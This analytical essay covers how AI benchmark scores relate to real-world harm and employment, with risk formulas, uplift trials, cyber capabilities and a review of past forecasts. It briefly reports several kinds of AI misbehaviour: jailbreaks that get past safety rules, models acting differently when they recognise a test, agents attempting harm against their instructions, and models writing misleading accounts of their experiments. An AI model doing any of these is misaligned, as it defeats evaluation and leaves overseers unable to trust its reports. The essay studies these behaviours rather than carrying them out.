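Claims about danger don't depend on most of the steps that link a test score to employment. A criminal can use a model without waiting for firms to adopt it, and one successful attack can do great harm even if AI has had no visible effect on economic output. But a test score measures only a small part of what determines how much harm a model will do.

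### Attempts, uplift, safeguards and losses

The harm a model adds depends on how often someone attempts harm, how much the model raises the chance of success, how often its safeguards fail, and how much damage each success does. The expected addition in a year is

$$R = A \times f \times (p_1 - p_0) \times L$$

Here $A$ is the number of attempts, $f$ is the share of those in which the attacker gets past the safeguards, and $L$ is the average loss from a success. The uplift is $p_1 - p_0$, the chance of success with AI minus the chance without it.

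In a hypothetical example, 200 people a year try to break into company networks. Without AI, 2% of them succeed, or four people. With a certain model, 6% would succeed, but its safeguards block three-quarters of the people who try to use it. The model therefore adds $200 \times 0.25 \times 0.04 = 2$ break-ins a year. If each break-in costs \$3 million, the added harm is \$6 million. Some people may also attempt break-ins only because the model is available. If there are 100 such people and the 75 blocked by the safeguards give up, the other 25 add 1.5 break-ins at the 6% success rate.

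An AI agent could also attempt harm by itself, against its instructions. Nobody would have made those attempts without AI, so $p_0$ is zero, and $A$ depends on how the model behaves.

A large uplift does not imply an equally large rise in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future laboratory trial with a fivefold uplift and associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is reasonable if most of the present risk comes from people or accidents that AI would hardly affect. For example, if a quarter of the risk grows fivefold and the rest stays the same, the total doubles.

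### From a 0.6% failure rate to \$10,000 a year

Most safety benchmarks mainly report how often a model does something it shouldn't. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

Yu and colleagues use copyright to show how a benchmark rate could lead to an estimate of loss. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo complied with 0.6% of copyright-related requests when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The example applies this rate to an imagined platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day.

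| Step | Estimate | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 a day | 3.65 million |
| Queries that use a jailbreak | 1% | 36,500 |
| Jailbreaks that work | 0.6% | 219 |
| Failures that lead to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% | 0.44 |
| Damages | \$31,591 each | about \$14,000 |

Yu and colleagues round the inputs to powers of ten and get about \$10,000. With a million daily users, the same method gives \$10 million.

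Several of the inputs are weak. The 1% comes from a collection of about a million real queries and covers jailbreaks of every kind, because nobody knows how many concern copyright. Including unrelated jailbreaks raises the estimate, but leaving out ordinary requests for copyrighted text lowers it. The 0.2% comes from dividing the 3,944 copyright suits filed in US federal courts each year by roughly two million takedown notices. Using it here assumes that every failure would draw a complaint, although most copyright owners would never see a private chat.

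The damages figure is also flawed because it is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the largest awards. An expected loss requires the ordinary average, which can be much higher. For awards of \$1,000 and \$1 million, the log-scale average is about \$31,600 and the ordinary average is \$500,500. If awards form a bell curve on the log scale, with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, their ordinary average is about \$400,000, which would make the yearly liability about 13 times as high.

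Yu and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration, and it can't predict what any platform will pay. It does show that a failure rate well below 1% can matter at a large scale, and which inputs an owner should measure first. Similar refusal rates can also lead to very different numbers of failures, depending on how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those for violent or extremist content. Real users ask for sexual content about 7.5 times as often, so failures to refuse it would be nearly ten times as common.

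The method suits copyright because courts and websites keep records. Nobody has comparable records of attempted biological attacks, so the inputs to the same calculation would mostly be guesses. The method also leaves out uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a user could do without it. That makes sense for copyright, since a platform may be liable even if the user could have found the text elsewhere. Applied to weapons, though, the method would count a model as dangerous even if it only repeated information available in any library.

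### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

Concluding from a high score that a model is dangerous requires evidence that it provides uplift and that it helps with the obstacles that stop people in practice. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result shows the model's knowledge, but not whether a novice could obtain that knowledge from it or use it.

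*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with language models also outscored experts using the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,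 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, and the counts imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +7 points. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

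This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a large uplift. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it, and that 15-point gap is well outside the interval. According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. But because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out a smaller uplift that might still matter.

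The trial also covered only part of a real attempt. It was easier than reality because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But its participants were novices and the models tested are now more than a year old, so it can't show what trained biologists could do with the models of late 2026.

### Claude Mythos and software flaws

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. An attacker needs to do both, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for each ability separately.

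The evidence on exploiting flaws is fairly clear. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues instead that AI capabilities "remain on trend", but it also notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in the CyBench benchmark. Once a model has completed a benchmark, the benchmark can't show the full size of that model's lead. Epoch AI's index includes newer benchmarks on which models can still score higher.

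The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would take professionals days. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, so the tests show what someone with that access might achieve with the model, but not how often attackers would get that far against a well-defended company.

It is less clear how much Mythos improved the search for flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was about 3.6 times the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to \$100 million in credits for using the model to secure important software. If the organisations were spending 3.6 times as much on the search, an older model that found as many flaws per dollar as before could have produced the same increase.

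Epoch AI also looked at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose code people and AI tools had already examined closely. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already good at finding flaws. Curl may also have few flaws left. For other software, the main benefit of Mythos may be fewer false alarms, which saves a lot of work for the people who check each report.

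Better exploits raise an attacker's chance of success, but defenders got access to Mythos first, and each flaw they repair makes attacks harder with or without AI. Stewart cites Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents have stayed flat since Claude Fable 5 was released in June. This is evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but it doesn't show that the models are harmless, because safeguards may be holding for now or attackers may need more time. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

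### Low scores and hidden ability

A low score is evidence of safety only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking because they had seen results from an early version, or from benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

The skill of the people using a model also affects the result. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat the novices they were helping, so the novices' scores understate what a more skilled user could achieve. METR warns that participants in the laboratory trial may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that other companies can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

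A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer, which is evidence about its safeguards, not about what it could do without them. The UK government reports that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, but they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

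Safeguards protect even less once anyone can download a model with similar abilities, because users can retrain it not to refuse. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best of these open-weight models scored about as well on cybersecurity in October 2026 as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A company that keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards may therefore delay its spread by only about half a year.

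### Models that recognise tests

Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between the two, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95% of test cases, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, it will misbehave in 9% of them, 18 times the rate seen in testing. But a model may recognise a test and behave no differently, in which case its test results are accurate. It might even behave worse in tests because it believes nobody can get hurt.

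Testers can look separately at the cases where the model didn't suspect it was being tested, but they need a lot of them. If a model is suspicious 95% of the time, 1,000 cases will include only about 50 where it isn't. Even if it behaves well in all 50, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Those 50 cases may also be unusual in other ways. More realistic tests and evidence from real use would help. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists monitoring models in use and investigating incidents alongside audits before release.

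### AI that speeds up AI research

Many people, including some at the leading AI companies, think that AI able to improve itself could be extremely dangerous. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a new training method, one of the abilities that self-improvement would require. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a method human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen.

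GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments to get a better result by chance, and their write-ups were misleading about this. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the published method, also failed to match it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably, despite these low scores. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

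Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and if the pace doubled, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, which means AI multiplied it by about 1.7. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.4 instead, AI multiplied it by only 1.3.

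The two studies are compatible because AI can speed up research without inventing anything, for example by doing much of the coding and analysis while people choose the ideas. By Amdahl's law, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires AI to help with at least 40% of the work, so people could still be doing more than half of it unaided. Epoch AI's test required a model to do the whole project alone. Failing it is good evidence against full automation by those models, but only weak evidence against a large speed-up.

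Both studies have important limits. Epoch AI tested a single invention. METR's estimate relies heavily on benchmarks whose tasks have clear answers, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate may not apply to more complex work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

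Surveys of a company's own staff are a poor substitute. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a survey about how staff used models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models without waiting for conclusive evidence, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

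This can be reasonable even if the harm is unlikely. A precaution is worth its yearly cost $c$ when

$$c < q \times r \times L$$

where $q$ is the yearly chance of the harm without the precaution, $r$ is the share of that chance it removes, and $L$ is the loss. Suppose safeguards cost \$50 million a year and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost \$1 trillion. They are worth having if the chance is above one in 10,000 a year. No laboratory trial could show that the chance is lower than that, so a company that waited for proof of danger might wait until the disaster happened.

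How much evidence a company needs also depends on whether it can reverse its decision. If it runs a model on its own computers, it can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial result. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it needs better evidence before release.

Trials that produce good evidence are usually too slow to keep up with new models. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks are still a good guide. It also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

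One objection is that the formula can justify almost any restriction, since someone can always imagine a loss large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Restrictions also have drawbacks. For example, filters for biological weapons information can block legitimate questions from scientists.

Another objection is that the thresholds for action can be arbitrary. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The danger hardly changes between 1.97 and 2, and nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish the two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models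 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An arbitrary threshold can still be useful, because a company commits to it before knowing which result would suit the company. But when measurements are this uncertain, responding in stages makes more sense than relying on a single cutoff. For instance, a company could add monitoring when the top of the confidence interval passes two, and take stronger measures when the central estimate does.

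Before an uplift trial, companies could also announce which results would lead them to tighten or relax their safeguards. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. A trial the size of Active Site's would probably detect a rise that large. It would usually miss a rise of three points, but even that rise could matter if many people made the attempt.

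## Joining the links and checking them against past forecasts

A company deciding on safeguards multiplies a probability by a loss. Someone forecasting AI's effect on an occupation multiplies a success rate by a share of tasks, a time saving and an adoption rate. Each of these numbers is uncertain, and their product is usually more uncertain than any of them.

### How errors combine

Suppose a forecaster multiplies five factors and is 90% sure of each to within a factor of 1.5, so a factor put at 60% could really be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. With $f_i$ as the uncertainty of each factor, the uncertainty of the product is

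$$F = \exp\sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2 + \dots + (\ln f_n)^2}$$

If five factors are each off by 1.5 times and the errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of $1.5^{\sqrt{5}}$, or about 2.5. If all five errors go the same way, nothing cancels, and the product can be off by a factor of $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. The range around an estimate of 10% is then 4% to 25% if the errors are independent, and 1.3% to 76% if they all go the same way.

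Errors in different factors are often correlated because one misjudgment can affect several of them. Someone who expects AI to improve more slowly than it does will underestimate its success on real tasks, its reliability and its adoption. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors raises the uncertainty from 2.5 to 4.8.

The factors can also be correlated. For example, agents might be able to take over 35% of the work at half of all firms and 10% at the other half. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second adopt them, agents would take over 11.5% of all work. Multiplying the average share of work (22.5%) by the average adoption rate (40%) gives only 9%, which is too low because the firms with the most to gain adopt more often.

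Caution at every step can produce a very low estimate. If five factors are really 80% each, their product is 33%. A forecaster who lowers each one to 60% to be safe gets 8%, which is about four times too low, even though no single guess looks unreasonable. Forecasters often make this mistake when they judge adoption by imagining today's agents. The factor should be the share of firms that would adopt an agent good enough to have passed the earlier steps, which is probably much higher.

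Leaving out a factor raises the estimate, because it is the same as setting that factor to 100%. Anyone who concludes from a score of 80% that AI will take over 80% of accounting has set every factor after the score to 100%.

### An invented forecast for accounting

Suppose a model scores 80% on an accounting benchmark today, and a forecaster wants to estimate what share of accountants' present working hours AI will take over in three years. Every estimate in this table is invented. For each link, the last column gives the range of the final answer if the forecaster knew that link exactly, assuming the errors are independent.

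| Link | Best estimate | 90% range | Range of the answer if this link were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the benchmark's tasks in three years | 95% | 91–99% | 3.7–21% |
| Share of that success that carries over to real tasks | 80% | 64–100% | 3.8–21% |
| Share of that work where the agent is dependable enough for the stakes | 70% | 50–98% | 4.0–20% |
| Share of accounting hours spent on tasks like these | 60% | 48–75% | 3.8–21% |
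| Share of the time still saved after briefing, checking and repairs | 70% | 54–91% | 3.9–21% |
| Share of the profession's work at firms that hand such tasks over | 40% | 20–80% | 5.3–15% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives

$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 \times 0.40 \approx 0.09$$

or about 9% of hours. The range is 3.7% to 21% if the errors are independent and 1.5% to 53% if they all go the same way.

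The benchmark score has little effect on the answer. If it stayed at 80% for three years, the answer would fall only from 8.9% to 7.5%. Adoption accounts for over 60% of the uncertainty (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale). The most useful study would therefore survey a representative sample of accounting firms on how much of each kind of work they plan to hand over, then check every six months how much they have handed over. If this narrowed the adoption estimate to between 29% and 56%, the answer would narrow to between 4.8% and 17%. A test on real client requests that estimated both the real-task and dependability links to within 10% would narrow it only to between 4.1% and 20%.

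A firm that has already decided to use the agent should rank the studies differently. Because its adoption is certain, the estimate rises to 22% of its hours, with a range of 13% to 38%. The agent's dependability then becomes the largest source of doubt, so the firm should run the test on real requests.

The forecaster can also check the answer against evidence from outside the chain. According to the GenAI Adoption Tracker, generative AI was already saving 2.2% of all American working hours in May 2026. Workers may overestimate how much time they save, but it would be surprising if accountants had handed over only 1.5% of their hours three years later.

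The result still isn't a forecast of jobs, because employment also depends on how demand responds. If agents take over 9% of the hours, output per accountant rises by about 10%. Under the simple demand formula, employment then falls about 5% if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and grows about 5% if it is 1.5.

### Evidence for each link

| Link | Assumption | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | Sign of failure |
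|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future score | The past trend continues | A line through a few recent models | Forecasts made in advance on several sets of tasks | New models keep landing outside the forecast range |
| Real task | Results carry over from the benchmark | A high score on tidy, public tasks | Blind grading on a random sample of real work | Performance drops at a second workplace |
| Dependable performance | The model succeeds nearly every time | One attempt per task | Hundreds of varied tasks, with repeats | Rewording a request changes the result |
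| Error cost | Remaining errors cost less than the model saves | Accuracy alone | A trial that counts harm and checking time | Checkers miss planted errors, or insurers refuse cover |
| More output | Saved time becomes finished work | Workers' own estimates | Finished work per hour in randomly chosen teams | Queues grow at the next step |
| Changed jobs | The tasks fill much of the job and separate cleanly from the rest | An exposure score | Records of time, handovers and repeated work | Staff fill the freed time with their other duties |
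| Adoption | Employers hand over much of the work | The share of firms that use any AI | The share of each kind of work handed over, tracked over time | Pilots never spread beyond one team |
| Employment | Sales grow less than output per worker | A fall in exposed occupations | Industry-wide payrolls linked to adoption dates | Prices fall and hiring rises |

Forecasts whose outcomes are now known show which of these links have failed in practice.

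### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

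Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table lists some of these forecasts alongside others from an earlier survey of 421 people, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, and Cybench tests hacking. Revenue is annualised.

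| Who made the forecast | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters Todd scored | METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters Todd scored | Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
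| Superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | \$90 billion | \$100 billion by July 2026 |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |

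Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also thought about scores in the wrong units. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model at 10% may be much closer to 20% than it looks.

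The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

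These errors are not all independent. Todd's two clear misses were forecasts of benchmark scores, and both depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so they amount to little more than one mistake.

"Almost everyone" is also too strong. The median forecasts in Epoch AI's survey were close for most benchmarks, but too high for SWE-bench Verified. On FrontierMath, the forecasters expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026. They were an unusual group, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the scores no better than those who expected them later.

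The survey's median revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. The survey had given forecasters a starting figure of \$4.7 billion that was partly out of date. But Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of about \$6.4 billion, at the top of the range of growth rates many of them used, would still have given only \$19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in the year. Even the AI 2027 scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at \$38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about \$65 billion. Todd's more recent median forecast of \$225 billion for the end of 2026 may instead be too high.

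### Cotra's revision after seven weeks

Cotra had come third among the 421 forecasters, but still had to revise a forecast seven weeks after making it. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of under about 15 hours and a 20% chance of over about 40. On 5 March, Cotra raised that guess to over 100 hours.

The main reason was Claude Opus 4.6's performance. METR's data included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, although both projects had unusually precise specifications.

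Cotra also gave a reason to expect horizons to lengthen quickly from this point. A team can usefully split up a month-long project, but not an hour of debugging. If very long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, with other agents assigning the work. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

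The January forecast failed at the first link, the choice of trend, and its range was too narrow. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, converted to the same 60% level as Cotra's range, shows slightly more uncertainty about an existing model than Cotra had about the best model ten months later.

It is hard to tell whether the revised figure is better, because METR's suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam's conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September. Applying GPT-5's slope gives a 50% horizon of around 145 hours, which would support the revision. But Todd wrote in October that an 80% horizon of about six hours seemed likely by the end of the year. Applying the same slope to Todd's figure gives a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, within Cotra's original range.

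### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, but allowed that "it might be 10 years" (quoted in The New Republic).

Instead, the number of radiologists enrolled with Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 (Imaging Technology News, 2024). Imaging volumes grew even faster, according to the American College of Radiology. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites average pay of \$571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 1,470 radiology jobs that had been open for more than 60 days in May 2026.

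The prediction about capability was early but not absurd. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, explains that most later products also looked for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them. The Chinese news report *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (澎湃新闻, 2026) describes a much broader model, DAMO RADAR, which appeared in September 2026 and looks for 146 conditions in 18 organs on abdominal CT scans. On scans from 300 patients, it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists. It still covers only part of the body, and doctors normally also know the patient's symptoms and history.

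Several later links failed as well. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital, and that 38% of the models that disclosed their number of test sites in 2024 had been tested at only one. Good test results had misled hospitals before. By 2010, software was helping to read about 74% of American mammograms, but a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those who saw prompts seem to have taken a missing prompt as a sign that the film was clear. A newer system did much better in the Swedish mammography trial.

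The consequences of errors were also serious enough to prevent unsupervised use. Some malpractice insurers don't cover diagnoses that software makes on its own, partly because one fault could harm thousands of patients. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

Hinton also overestimated how much of the job was reading scans. In Big Technology's June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he recalled basing his picture of the profession on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted images. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The figure is old, and a commenter on Mousa's article notes that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides read scans.

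In the DAMO RADAR study, AI assistance cut the time spent reading scans by 30.7%. Since reading takes up 36% of a radiologist's time, that saves 11% of their total time, so each one could handle about 12% more scans. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If demand for scans grew that much, hospitals would need 11% more radiologists even with the tool.

If AI read every scan alone, and the other work per scan stayed the same, each radiologist could handle 1.56 times as many. Hospitals would need 20% fewer radiologists after a 25% rise in demand, and scans would have to increase by 56% to keep everyone employed. That could happen. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, reading became much faster, and the number of scans per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. But ageing and wider insurance have also raised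 demand, so radiologists' job growth doesn't prove that faster reading creates enough extra work to make up for the time it saves.

Hinton now accepts that he misjudged demand and the rest of the radiologist's job, but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 he similarly said he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Gans, the economist who co-wrote *O-Ring Automation*, was present when Hinton spoke in 2016 and separates the prediction that AI would read scans from the advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what radiologists do, who pays for scans and who is liable for mistakes.

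Gans also compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, arguing that because the job most clearly at risk has survived, people should be more confident about other jobs. This argument is only partly convincing. Until recently hospitals had no AI that could do most of the reading, so the past decade shows what happens to a job when AI does small parts of it under supervision. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do the main task alone, or in occupations such as programming, where no law requires a licensed person to sign off the work.

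*The New Republic*'s writer, a doctor in training, knew several people who chose careers other than radiology because of such predictions. A radiology residency often takes five or six years, so some of them could have been filling today's vacancies.

### Capability, revenue and jobs

Recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been about right or too low, and revenue forecasts have mostly been too low. Predictions of job losses have more often been too high or too early. For example, respondents to McKinsey's surveys expected AI to shrink their workforce more often than they later said it had. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or total employment by now.

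Revenue depends on fewer links than employment does. If a firm buys 1,000 subscriptions, the AI company's revenue rises immediately, whether or not the firm's staff finish more work. For the same purchase to reduce employment, the staff must save time, the firm must use that time to produce more or shrink its teams, and customers must not order enough extra work to offset the time saved.

Company leaders' missed forecasts partly fit this explanation. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of all software code by the end of 2025, which did not happen. He was forecasting how widely programmers around the world would adopt AI as well as what models could do.

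The comparison is still uneven because benchmark forecasts can be checked within months, while predictions about jobs may take a decade. Few job predictions have been settled, and famous failures dominate those that have. A forecast of "no large effect" also tends to do better over short periods, because employment changes slowly. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and that period hasn't ended. If firms take years to reorganise, an unexpected change in capability in 2026 might not show up in employment figures until 2029.

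Such predictions would be easier to learn from if forecasters attached a number and a date to each link. In 2016, Hinton might have separately forecast the share of conditions AI could detect as well as a specialist, the share of scans it would read without a doctor, and the number of practising radiologists. By 2021, readers could have seen that scans were still going to doctors, long before the shortage made the advice look wrong.
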